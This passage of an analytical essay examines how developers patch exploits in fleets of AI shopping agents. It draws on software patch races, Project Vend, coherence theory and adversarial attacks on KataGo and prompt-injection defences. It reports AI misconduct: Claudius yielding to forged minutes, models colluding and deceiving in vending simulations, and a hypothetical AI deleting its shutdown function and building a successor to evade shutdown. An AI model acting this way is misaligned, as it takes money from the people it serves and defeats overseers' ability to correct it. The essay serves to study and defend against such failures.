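It made that judgement about WordPress, software for building websites, which released an emergency patch on 17 July 2026. The flaw let a stranger take over a standard site without a password. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were using the flaw about an hour and a half after the patch came out. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records the first suspicious probing at 23:29 UTC and the first clear attempt to exploit part of the flaw 13 minutes later. Over the next two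 days, researchers reverse engineered the patch and working exploit code began to circulate. WordPress can update itself. Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher found the flaw, says automatic updates went out to many sites straight away, but millions remained vulnerable. If the number of unpatched sites halved every 30 days, only about one site in 700 would have had the patch after 90 minutes.

The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows how hard it is to get a patch to everyone before attackers learn of the flaw. About 70 percent of websites use PHP. On 11 August, the security firm Calif and OpenAI each reported a way for a stranger to run code on a server through an error in how PHP handled running out of memory. The maintainers arranged for the largest web hosting companies to get the fix before its planned public release on 22 October. According to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the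 pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026), they did this because a few large hosts run a great many sites, so telling them first would protect the most servers while telling the fewest people.

The secret came out two days early. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes several leaks on 20 October, including a forum post, screenshots of an exploit tool and public confirmation from a security company. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Chainguard, which supplies software packages, was also accused of breaking the embargo. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Meanwhile, website owners were sharing advice to switch off a PHP setting that, Daubois explains, affected only the other, related flaw. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already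 Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that on the day of the release, operators were still trying to work out whether they ran PHP at all and whether the fix had been installed properly.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, days before the patches, with mass activity beginning shortly after their release. The first attackers therefore can't have learned of the flaw from the public patch. Whittaker suggests that they either stole the details or found the flaw themselves. The increase after the release is consistent with attackers learning from the patches, but the leaks had happened only a day before, so it is hard to tell which caused it. WordPress is the clearer example.

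The mass break-ins many people expected did not happen. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Japanese banks still went offline. Whittaker attributes the lack of mass break-ins partly to the early access for large hosts and partly to luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. Most exploits of a shopping agent would be easier, since the headphone seller needs only the right phrase.

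A hosted model gives attackers much less to compare, because its developer needn't publish the new weights or instructions, or even announce a change. The seller using the phrase will notice that it has stopped working, but sellers who never knew the phrase will learn nothing. This protection is weaker if customers who pinned the old version can still use it. An attacker with access to both versions could show them the same thousand product pages and look for pages where their choices differ. Such a page may contain a phrase that still works on the pinned copies. If the weights of both versions are public, the attacker can run this comparison privately and as often as necessary. Detailed release notes would make the comparison unnecessary, and could also suggest phrases to try on a competing developer's agent.

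If the developer keeps quiet, customers with pinned versions or fine-tuned models won't know that they need to act. The developer can warn them privately, as PHP's maintainers warned the hosts, but each additional customer who knows could leak the information.

### When the update itself is the problem

PHP's maintainers could have avoided the emergency by repairing the flaw when they first saw signs of it in 2024. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) explains why they didn't. Every repair they considered risked a regression. One might break existing programs, another might give attackers a new way to crash sites, and a third would have forced many outside programmers to change their extensions. Nobody yet knew how to exploit the flaw, the small team decided by consensus, and its members feared releasing the wrong repair. Work stopped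 and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls a structural failure. The eventual fix changed 390 files. Four weeks later, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that another round of patches had to deal with an incomplete fix for the October flaws.

The outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 shows that such caution is reasonable. Its Falcon software runs in the innermost part of Windows, where a fault can bring down the whole computer. The company regularly sends Falcon small files with new rules for recognising attacks. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the outage developed as follows:

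1. In February 2024, the company released a version of Falcon with a new type of rule. The definition of the rule listed 21 inputs, but the code that ran it supplied only 20.
2. Tests missed the mismatch. The test rules, and the first rules sent to customers, accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to look at it.
3. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent out a file with a rule that did check the 21st input. An automatic checker approved the file because it, too, assumed that there were 21 inputs.
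4. Falcon tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. Many computers restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.
5. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but many of the crashing ones couldn't stay on long enough to get the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

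Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. No attacker was involved, and the computers failed together because they had all received the same file from the same company within just over an hour.

CrowdStrike let customers keep the Falcon program one or two versions behind the latest, but that setting didn't apply to rule files, so customers who had pinned an older version were no safer. A customer who pins an agent's model has the same problem if the developer can still change the agent's instructions or the software around it.

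In *Software Monocultures*, a consultant's defence of standardised systems, Plato considers the outage irritating but normal and notes that most organisations recovered within hours. He recommends automating updates and being ready to return quickly to a version known to work. Both are sensible, but they can conflict. Automatic updating is how the faulty file spread so fast, and withdrawing it didn't help computers that had stopped working, because they had to be running to receive the correction.

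A hosted agent avoids this last difficulty, because the developer can restore the old version on its servers even if the new one doesn't work. xAI did roughly this with Grok, its chatbot that answers users' posts on the social network X. On 7 July 2025 xAI changed the code that supplied Grok's instructions. The new instructions told Grok, among other things, not to worry about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Over the next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI turned off Grok's replies, removed the instructions and later apologised. It said the faulty code had been active for 16 hours and the underlying model was not the cause.

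Every Grok reply on X came from the same model with the same new instructions, so a few lines of text changed all the copies in the same way. CrowdStrike withdrew its mistake in 78 minutes, while xAI took 16 hours, but Grok was much easier to repair. Repairing a hosted agent doesn't undo what it has already done. xAI could delete the posts, but millions of people may have seen them, and the developer of a shopping agent can't reverse a purchase by restoring last week's model.

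Some failures are also easier to notice than others. A crashed computer or a chatbot that praises Hitler is obvious, but an update that made the shopping agent pay 1 percent too much for everything could stay in place for months.

### Releasing in stages

Developers limit this danger with a staged release. They give the new version to a small share of copies, watch for problems, and gradually extend it to the rest. If something goes wrong, they roll back, returning the copies to the previous version. CrowdStrike had not released its rule files in stages before the outage. Afterwards, it promised to do so and to let customers decide when to receive the files.

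Waiting has a price when the update is a patch, because the copies outside the trial remain open to the exploit. Suppose the trial lasts *d* days and each unpatched copy loses *l* per day. The update has a chance *q* of containing a serious fault that would cost *B* per copy, and the trial has a chance *p* of revealing such a fault. Waiting then costs each remaining copy *l·d* and saves it *p·q·B* on average, so the trial is worthwhile if

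*p·q·B* > *l·d*.

The size of the fleet doesn't affect whether a trial is worthwhile. If delaying the fix loses 20 cents per copy per day, the update has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault, and a trial is certain to reveal it, then a two-day trial is worthwhile if the fault would cost more than $40 per copy. If an hour is enough to reveal the fault, as it would be for a crash, the threshold drops to 83 cents. An hour's trial on a few thousand computers would probably have spared CrowdStrike's customers most of the outage, with little loss of protection.

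The condition also shows how a developer's interests can differ from its customers'. If the developer bears only 1 percent of the losses from exploits but the full cost of a faulty update, waiting two days costs it 0.4 cents per copy instead of 40 cents. It will tend to run longer trials than customers would choose, and the seller will keep collecting money from the exploit during that time.

Small faults need longer trials. If each copy's daily spending varies by about $20, as before, the daily average over a trial of 10,000 copies varies by about 20 cents. A fault that costs each copy a dollar a day should show up on the first day. One that costs ten cents a day would take about 16 days to reach twice the random variation in the trial's average, and by then each copy outside the trial would have lost $3.20 to the exploit.

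During the trial, the developer deliberately runs the new version on some copies of the agent and the old version on others. This limits the damage from a bad update and also lets the developer check whether the patch reduces losses. Comparing the two groups is more reliable than comparing this week with last week, because a rise in market prices affects both groups. Attackers can also compare versions. Someone with several accounts may find that some have the new version and some the old, and can then look for differences even if the developer keeps no pinned versions.

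Rolling back a patch also brings back the exploit it stopped. If the developer combines the patch against the headphone seller with a new checkout feature, and the feature fails, a rollback leaves every copy open to the seller again. Developers can roll back a harmful update, as OpenAI did with an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but this avoids the problem only if the older version is safe to return to. An urgent patch should therefore go out by itself, so that a fault in another change never forces the developer to choose between keeping the fault and reopening the exploit.

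## Choose what to change after an exploit: the surroundings, the rules or the preferences

A developer that can update every copy of an agent within an hour still has to decide what to change. It can change the agent's surroundings, for instance by banning a dishonest seller. It can add a rule that applies after the agent makes a choice but before the customer's money is spent. Or it can retrain the model so that the agent chooses differently. Only retraining can make the model's preferences more coherent, but it is rarely the cheapest option.

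### Five patches for the fruit trader

The fruit agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and it pays the trader a cent for every swap. The table compares five patches for a copy that starts with an apple.

| Patch | What the trader can still take from the copy | Are the preferences still circular? | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the trader | Nothing, until the trader opens a new account | Yes | Customers lose the trader's honest offers |
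| Allow one swap a day | One cent a day | Yes | The agent refuses some useful exchanges |
| Forbid trading back to anything given up | Two cents, once | Yes | Customers can't undo an exchange |
| Retrain the agent to prefer apples to quinces | Nothing | No | Customers who like quinces get apples |
| Train against incoherence in general | Nothing, if the training fully succeeds | No | Any preference may change |

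Blocking the trader is quick, but the agent can lose the same money without meeting anyone dishonest. Suppose one ordinary shop stocks quinces, another pears and a third apples, and each exchanges fruit for a one-cent fee. The agent will go round all three repeatedly, and the developer will have nobody to block.

A daily cap limits the loss to $10,000 a day for the whole fleet. A cap on the total number of swaps would end the loss, but the fruit each customer ends up with would then depend on the number the developer picked. A customer who starts with an apple ends up with a quince after one swap, a pear after two and an apple again after three.

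Forbidding trades back stops the money pump before it completes a cycle. The agent swaps its apple for a quince and the quince for a pear, and then the software blocks the trade back to an apple. The agent has paid two cents to replace an apple with a pear, which it likes less. In a circle of *k* goods, this one-off loss could reach *k* − 1 cents. The developer also has to decide how long the software should keep records of past trades. If it deletes them after a week, the trader can repeat the exploit every week. If it keeps them forever, a customer who once gave up an apple can never trade for another.

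Retraining removes the circle, but the developer has to choose which preference to reverse. Reversing the preference for quinces over apples puts apples first, reversing pears over quinces puts quinces first, and reversing apples over pears puts pears first. All three rankings are coherent, and the developer can't tell from the exploit which one is right, so it has to find out what its customers like.

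Deleting a preference without replacing it with its opposite may not stop the exploit. Suppose retraining leaves the agent with no preference between quinces and apples. It may then trade its apple for a quince at no charge, pay a cent to trade the quince for a pear, and pay another cent to get the apple back, ending up two cents poorer.

General training against incoherence would stop this pump and every other, including those no trader has discovered yet. But it gives the developer the least control over the result, because it requires only that the preferences fit together, which many different sets of preferences would satisfy.

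### Gaps instead of circles

The patches that leave the agent's circular preferences in place all work by overriding one of them. Such an agent must at some point choose against one of its preferences anyway, even if no trader is involved. For example, if it can take one of three free fruits, an apple, a pear or a quince, it will prefer one of the others to whichever it takes.

Preferences can also be incoherent without being circular. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents who avoid sure losses must maximise expected utility, and he bases his case on agents that violate completeness. In one of his examples, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none after a dollar is added to the egg. If they had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this kind of lack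 of preference a preferential gap.

An agent with a gap in its preferences can lose money too. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. But its preferences never required it to accept either swap, so it can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, it would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone.

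Thornley shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. The proof is by contradiction:

1. The agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. Because it saw this choice coming, it would not have got here if both B and C were worse than A.
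2. Suppose B is worse than A. The policy then tells the agent to take C.
3. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then A would be better than B and B better than C, so by transitivity A would be better than C as well.
4. Both B and C would then be worse than A, which contradicts the first step.

The fruit agent doesn't meet the transitivity condition, so the policy makes it refuse a fruit that it prefers to the one it has. Once it has swapped its apple for a quince, the policy forbids it from taking the pear, because it prefers the apple it turned down to the pear. It stops with the quince, having lost one cent, which is one cent less than it would lose under the rule against trading back.

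Replying to Thornley in an online discussion, Yudkowsky argued that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object if a trader swaps them in whichever direction helps to complete a pump. He said this meant that the threat of loss supports completeness as well as transitivity. He combined this with the complete class theorem, under which any undominated policy must maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities, and concluded that at least one coherence theorem exists. Thornley answered that the theorem assumes complete preferences, and that an agent following his policy would object to the swap. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of behaviour that is incoherent but not dominated. He compared Thornley's argument to saying that nobody can exploit a rock because it has no preferences.

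Thornley seems right on the narrow point, because his policy does refuse the swap Yudkowsky describes. The egg and the album also provide the kind of example Yudkowsky wanted. An agent that started with the album may trade it for the bare egg, while one that earlier turned down the egg with the dollar will refuse. But Thornley concedes that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He disputes that money pumps would later turn an agent into one if it wasn't one already.

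Thornley's policy is difficult to apply across a fleet because a copy that starts a new session may have no record of what the customer has already turned down. The developer would have to store earlier offers in the customer's account. The policy would then be one more rule in the developer's software and would not change the gaps in the model's preferences.

The policy also protects each copy separately, so a trader can still profit from the fleet by dealing with two copies at once. Suppose one customer owns headphones with a $1 case, another owns a speaker, and both copies have a gap between headphones and speakers, with or without the case. The trader swaps a speaker for the first customer's headphones and case, keeps the case, and swaps the headphones for the second customer's speaker. Neither copy has broken the policy, and the trader is $1 richer. Half a million such pairs would bring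 in $500,000. This may not count as exploitation, because neither customer has ended up with something the agent likes less, and ordinary dealers earn a margin in much the same way, although a single agent that owned both customers' items would have refused the deal.

### A shop agent that gave discounts

Companies often apply several patches at once, which makes real cases harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and employees tried to exploit it for fun.

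In the first phase, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Employees found that they could get discounts by asking, and Claudius handed out numerous discount codes. It also gave away items including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

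One employee asked why Claudius gave staff 25 percent off when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. AI Impacts sets conditions for an agent to reform itself. Claudius arguably met those about noticing the problem and responding to it, but it had no way to make the change last.

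Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. The company proposed better instructions and tools in the near term, and perhaps later training that rewarded sound business decisions. For the second phase, it used only the near-term remedies and newer general-purpose models. It didn't train a model for the shop or add defences against manipulation.

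According to Anthropic, procedures were among the most effective changes. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which led to higher prices and longer waits. The inventory system always showed what each item had cost, and Claudius could send payment links to collect money before placing an order. Firmer instructions also helped reduce unwise discounts.

The company also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. After that, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. One full refund costs as much revenue as four discounts of 25 percent on the same item, so some of the loss may have shifted from discounts to refunds. The manager approved roughly 89 percent of requests to go easy on customers and refused just over a hundred.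 Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money in spite of the manager, noting that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

The shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the second phase went on. It is hard to tell which change caused this, because Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 while adding the procedures and tools. The employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the shop faced less pressure.

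A change of model can make a large difference by itself. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, the startup that built the shop's equipment, each model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Grok 4.6 with $9,047. The procedures may also have helped, but Project Vend can't show how much.

The eagerness to please remained after all these changes. Claudius and its manager were about to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months in advance, until somebody told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. In a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed without evidence to speak for a whole department, and Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had become chief executive. These exploits did not require circular preferences, because a shopkeeper that consistently cares more about delighting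 its customers than about profit could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still give away its stock.

### Forged minutes and real shops

Anthropic then let outsiders try both versions. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in the paper's newsroom. The first version initially refused to stock cigarettes or order a PlayStation. But nearly 70 journalists had access to it, and one of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced two hours of free goods. Later, a colleague accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It cut every price to zero and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

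The second version had the newer model and the manager, and for a while it refused to lower prices. Long returned with a forged company document and the minutes of an invented board meeting, which suspended the manager's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius warned the manager that this looked like fraud, and the manager asked for confirmation from a real board member. After the two agents discussed it, the manager accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again.

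Because of the manager, a customer now needed to deceive whoever the shopkeeper obeyed, rather than the shopkeeper itself. In Anthropic's office, the manager had told Claudius never to price anything at a margin below 50 percent, but this rule was only a message from one agent to another. A checkout program that rejected any price below cost would have been much harder to bypass.

The newsroom comparison is complicated too. The second version had more supervision but also looser limits, because it could place orders of up to $80 by itself, whereas a person had to approve the first version's purchases. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the conversation had grown too long for the model to keep track of its instructions. The model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use.

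Andon Labs moved on to real shops in 2026, but exploitation has not been their main problem. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, where a Claude-based agent called Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September. A staff member told Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that customers most consistently haggle with Luna and ask for discounts. The reporter Slashdot quotes complained that the shop was empty and sold nothing useful. The shop's revenue fell far short of the cost of running the model.

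The company's café in Stockholm has done no better. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it took in $5,700 in about its first month and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs attributes this to the agent forgetting old orders once they drop out of the text it can process at one time. By November the café was still unprofitable and made fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Full immunity to exploits would not have rescued either business, which supports Bales's suggestion that effort may be better spent on other kinds of competence.

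### A penalty for inconsistent choices

Project Vend's developers left the model's preferences alone, but a developer could target incoherence directly. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes three penalties for incoherence, each of which is zero when some consistent objective could explain the model's choices. The first is the guaranteed profit from the Dutch book experiments, the second covers choices under uncertainty, and the third covers ordinary shopping and is based on a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967.

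Imagine an agent that buys fruit in two successive weeks.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | The agent buys | It pays | The other week's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 the agent bought the basket with four pears when it could have bought the basket with four apples and had $2 left over, so it seems to prefer the basket with four pears. In week 2 it bought the basket with four apples when it could have bought the one with four pears and had $2 left over. If it always prefers more fruit to less, no ranking of baskets explains both choices.

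Afriat's theorem generalises this to any number of goods and purchases. Let *xₜ* be the basket that the agent buys at prices *pₜ*, so that it spends *pₜ·xₜ*. The basket *xₜ* is revealed preferred to *xₛ* if the agent bought *xₜ* when *xₛ* cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases links the two. The agent is consistent if, whenever *xₜ* is revealed preferred to *xₛ*,

*pₛ·xₜ* ≥ *pₛ·xₛ*.

The preferred basket must not have been strictly cheaper on the day the agent bought the other one. Afriat proved that purchases pass this test exactly when the agent could have been maximising some utility function in which more is better. The test follows chains of preferences, so it detects circles of any length.

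Purchases either pass or fail, but training works better with a measure of how badly they fail. Andrews therefore uses an index that Afriat introduced in 1973. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, a basket counts as rejected only if it cost at most *e* times what the agent spent. Lowering *e* removes comparisons, and the index is the highest *e* at which the remaining ones don't conflict. In the fruit example, each rejected basket cost 80 percent of the budget, so the index is 0.8. The penalty is one minus the index, or 0.2.

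When two costs are exactly equal, the index can stay at 1 despite a contradiction. Andrews proves that the chance of this is zero if the developer draws prices at random from a continuous range. He also considers measuring the money a trader could extract, which in the example is $4 on $20 of spending. But that amount can jump when the agent's choices change only slightly, which makes it less suitable for training.

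A developer could generate thousands of such shopping problems, have the model solve them and train it to reduce the penalty, without any human judging the answers. Andrews would also ask the model the same question in different words and penalise contradictory replies. That should discourage quirks like the effect of menu position that Buchanan and Foster found.

The proposal is the clearest way to make every copy more coherent with a patch, though Andrews has not trained a model with it. He stresses that the penalties aren't enough on their own, because a model may be perfectly consistent and pursue terrible objectives. An agent that spends its whole budget on pears at any price has a penalty of zero, whether or not its owner likes pears. So does an agent that consistently overvalues one seller's headphones.

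Simple shopping problems may also leave little for the training to improve. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's index, better than human subjects in similar experiments. He expects richer problems to expose more inconsistency. In another study he cites, giving models a role such as a biotechnology expert made their choices substantially less consistent. When customers write their own instructions, training that succeeds with the developer's standard instructions may therefore not carry over to all of theirs.

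### Models that became coherent without a trader

Andrews summarises much of the evidence that language models have already become more coherent in several respects. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that later generations of models departed less from rational choice. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, although some of the goals that emerged were unappealing. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms, but substantially fewer when models reasoned more before answering. The finding about larger models is contested, because Ajayi and colleagues (2026) still found a lot of incoherence in further tests.

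Nothing in these findings suggests that exploitation caused the improvements, which would have required somebody to take money from the models and their developers to respond. The improvements came with newer models, larger models and longer reasoning, all of which developers want for many other reasons. Longer reasoning lets a model compare its answers, as it could when Andrews and Sarkar asked all their questions about a stock at once.

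Training for accuracy can also produce coherence without a bookmaker. Suppose a model gives rain a 60 percent chance and no rain a 60 percent chance, and its training penalises the square of each error. Whether or not it rains, one error is 0.4 and the other is 0.6, so the total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If the model had given each a 50 percent chance, the penalty would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Because the incoherent forecast gets a larger penalty in either case, training pushes the model away from it.

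That may explain a result by Chandak and colleagues (2025), which Andrews also cites. They rewarded a model for forecasting real events correctly, and its forecasts became more consistent even though they had not trained it for consistency. The process that produced the model also made it more coherent, which is a version of the route that Grace left largely unexamined. The result also supports part of Bales's reconstruction, since the developer was trying to make the model competent and it became more coherent as well.

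On this evidence, exploitation could still play a smaller, indirect role. Developers read about embarrassing failures like the newsroom's, which may influence what they train for next. They could also deliberately include exploitation in training by having agents do business with rivals that try to cheat them.

A July 2026 simulation gives an idea of what agents might learn. The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how Andon Labs had several models run competing vending machines on an imaginary street. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell water for at least $2.15 a bottle, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight. It sent Sol an angry email, matched the lower price, and later became the most ruthless competitor of all.

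In this case the exploited agent reformed itself without needing a developer to step in. But it changed only its tactics and kept its preferences, since its task from the beginning was to make more money than the others. What it learned lasted only for that simulated year, and a fresh copy might accept Sol's offer again.

If a developer trained its next model on many such years and rewarded the final bank balance, every copy would inherit what the model learned. The agents would probably become harder to cheat, but coherence might be a small part of what they learned. Andon Labs has watched models lie, cheat and collude to get ahead in these simulations. A shopping agent trained this way might stop overpaying for headphones but also start deceiving sellers.

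## Test whether the fix holds

A developer that has patched its agent will naturally run the exploit again to see whether it still works. If it fails, the patch stops the attack that the developer already knew about. But the headphone seller may find another phrase, the agent may have become worse at shopping, and next month's release may undo the repair. A fuller test has five steps:

1. Replay the exploit. The patched agent visits the original product page many times, and the developer checks what it pays.
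2. Try variations. The developer rewords the phrase and tries it on other products. If it trained the agent on some of the rewordings, it tests with different ones.
3. Let a tester adapt. Someone who knows how the patch works gets the patched agent and a budget, and looks for a new exploit.
4. Check for regressions. The old and new versions do the same ordinary shopping, and the developer compares the results.
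5. Measure again after the next update. The developer repeats the other steps on every later version.

The developer must replay the phrase used in the attack many times, because a patch may make it work less often without stopping it. If the phrase fails *n* times in a row, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 failures the rate could still be almost 1 percent, so sending the phrase once to each of a million copies could exploit nearly 10,000 of them.

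The adaptive tester gives the developer an estimate of *S*, the cost of searching for a new exploit, rather than a pass or a fail. If the tester spends $50,000 before finding one, *S* is about $50,000 for an equally capable seller.

### Blocked exploits return in other forms

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Patch resistance* calls a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple solutions would only recreate it somewhere else. For example, programmers give an AI a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more of its goals if nobody switches it off. They penalise the AI for deleting the function, so it writes another function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalise it for running after a shutdown, so it builds a separate agent to continue its work.

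Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how, when a penalty rules out the option an AI judges best, the AI may next choose a very similar option that the penalty doesn't cover.

If the payment software forbids the fruit agent to trade back to anything it has given up, the agent will still prefer an apple to its pear. It might sell the pear for cash and buy an apple, which the software doesn't count as a trade. With other exploits, the exploiter looks for the way around the fix. The headphone seller looks for the phrase closest to the old one that still works, so the exploit can return even if the agent isn't looking for a workaround.

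Patches also fail when the behaviour people want is too complicated for simple rules. Arbital compares this to early AI research, when programmers without causal models kept adding special rules for cases such as an earthquake setting off a burglar alarm. A compact causal model now covers those cases. A general fix for an agent would similarly replace many patches with one change.

The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an AI might also learn the general rule from the patches. A comment on the post adds that people who patch chatbots know their systems well enough to tell when they should repair the model instead. Experiments with the board game Go offer an unusually clean test of how well a system generalises from examples of an attack.

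### Three attempts to repair a Go program

KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97 percent of its games, although amateurs can beat it. Roughly, it steers the game towards ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer, and it also works on several Go programs by other developers.

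In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. They had reason to expect Go to favour the defender, because the attacker can make only legal moves, a program can become harder to trick without playing worse in ordinary games, and the countermeasure is easy to explain to a beginner.

KataGo's developer had already adopted one defence. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from hand-written positions that showed the attack. The original attacker stopped winning, but attackers that went on training against the defended program won 47 percent of games against the May 2023 version and 65 percent against the December 2023 version. The developer then added examples of the newer attacks. Another retrained attacker still won 56 percent of games against the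 May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched sixteen times as much before each move.

An attacker that started from an earlier stage of training found an unrelated exploit, which was to get KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The attacker won 91 percent of games against the December version when KataGo searched relatively little.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest attacker, then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type had caused the problem.

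| Defence | Win rate of the original attack | Highest win rate of an attacker trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Same attack |
| Practice from example positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent at most | 90% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs used different amounts of search in these games, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. But anyone who only replayed the original attack would have concluded that all three worked.

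Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. People find the variations no harder to answer than the original, but what KataGo learned from some of them didn't carry over well to others. A general fix exists, in the sense that a beginner can learn it, but KataGo didn't learn it from thousands of examples, even though it outplays every human.

The defences made attacks harder. A fresh attacker won 81 percent of games against the program that had been through nine rounds, but only 4 percent when the program searched eight times as much. However, the attacker that won 92 percent of its games needed only 8 percent as much computation as the defence had taken.

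All these attackers trained against a frozen opponent. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender could instead update its program while an attacker is still learning. The developer of a hosted agent can do that if it can tell a seller's test purchases from ordinary ones.

Experiments on other systems have had similar results. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut successful attacks on its weakest point from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker then found a different weak point, and the software's accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96 to 94.5 percent.

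In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents revised attacks and defences for two robots over eight rounds. New attacks defeated old defences, and around the fifth round the attackers began to target a new defence itself. The researchers also ran one robot's defence with no attack, which is a simple way to look for regressions because any trouble must then come from the defence.

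### Practice against automated attackers

The developer of a fleet can also automate the adaptive tester. *GPT-Red* (2026) does this for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for an agent to read so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. An attacking model and a defending model train against each other. The attacking model writes a message, and if the message passes a validity check, the system inserts it into a recorded task and the defending model continues from there.

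The defenders' resistance rose almost steadily on tests not used in training. Defenders that faced a trained attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant. This is more encouraging than the Go results, but it doesn't show how a finished defender would cope with a new attacker trained specifically to beat it, the kind of attacker that defeated KataGo. The attackers also often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so a defender could become very good at resisting those and learn little about others. Training each attacker against several defenders made the attacks more varied.

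Resistance to one kind of attack can also fall from one release to the next. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attempts to get harmful requests past Anthropic's models succeeded 5.76 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent against Fable 5 and 8.19 percent against a later point release. Arbital predicts that whatever needed repeated patching at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model will resist the headphone seller as well as the old one did.

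### When the tester shares the agent's blind spots

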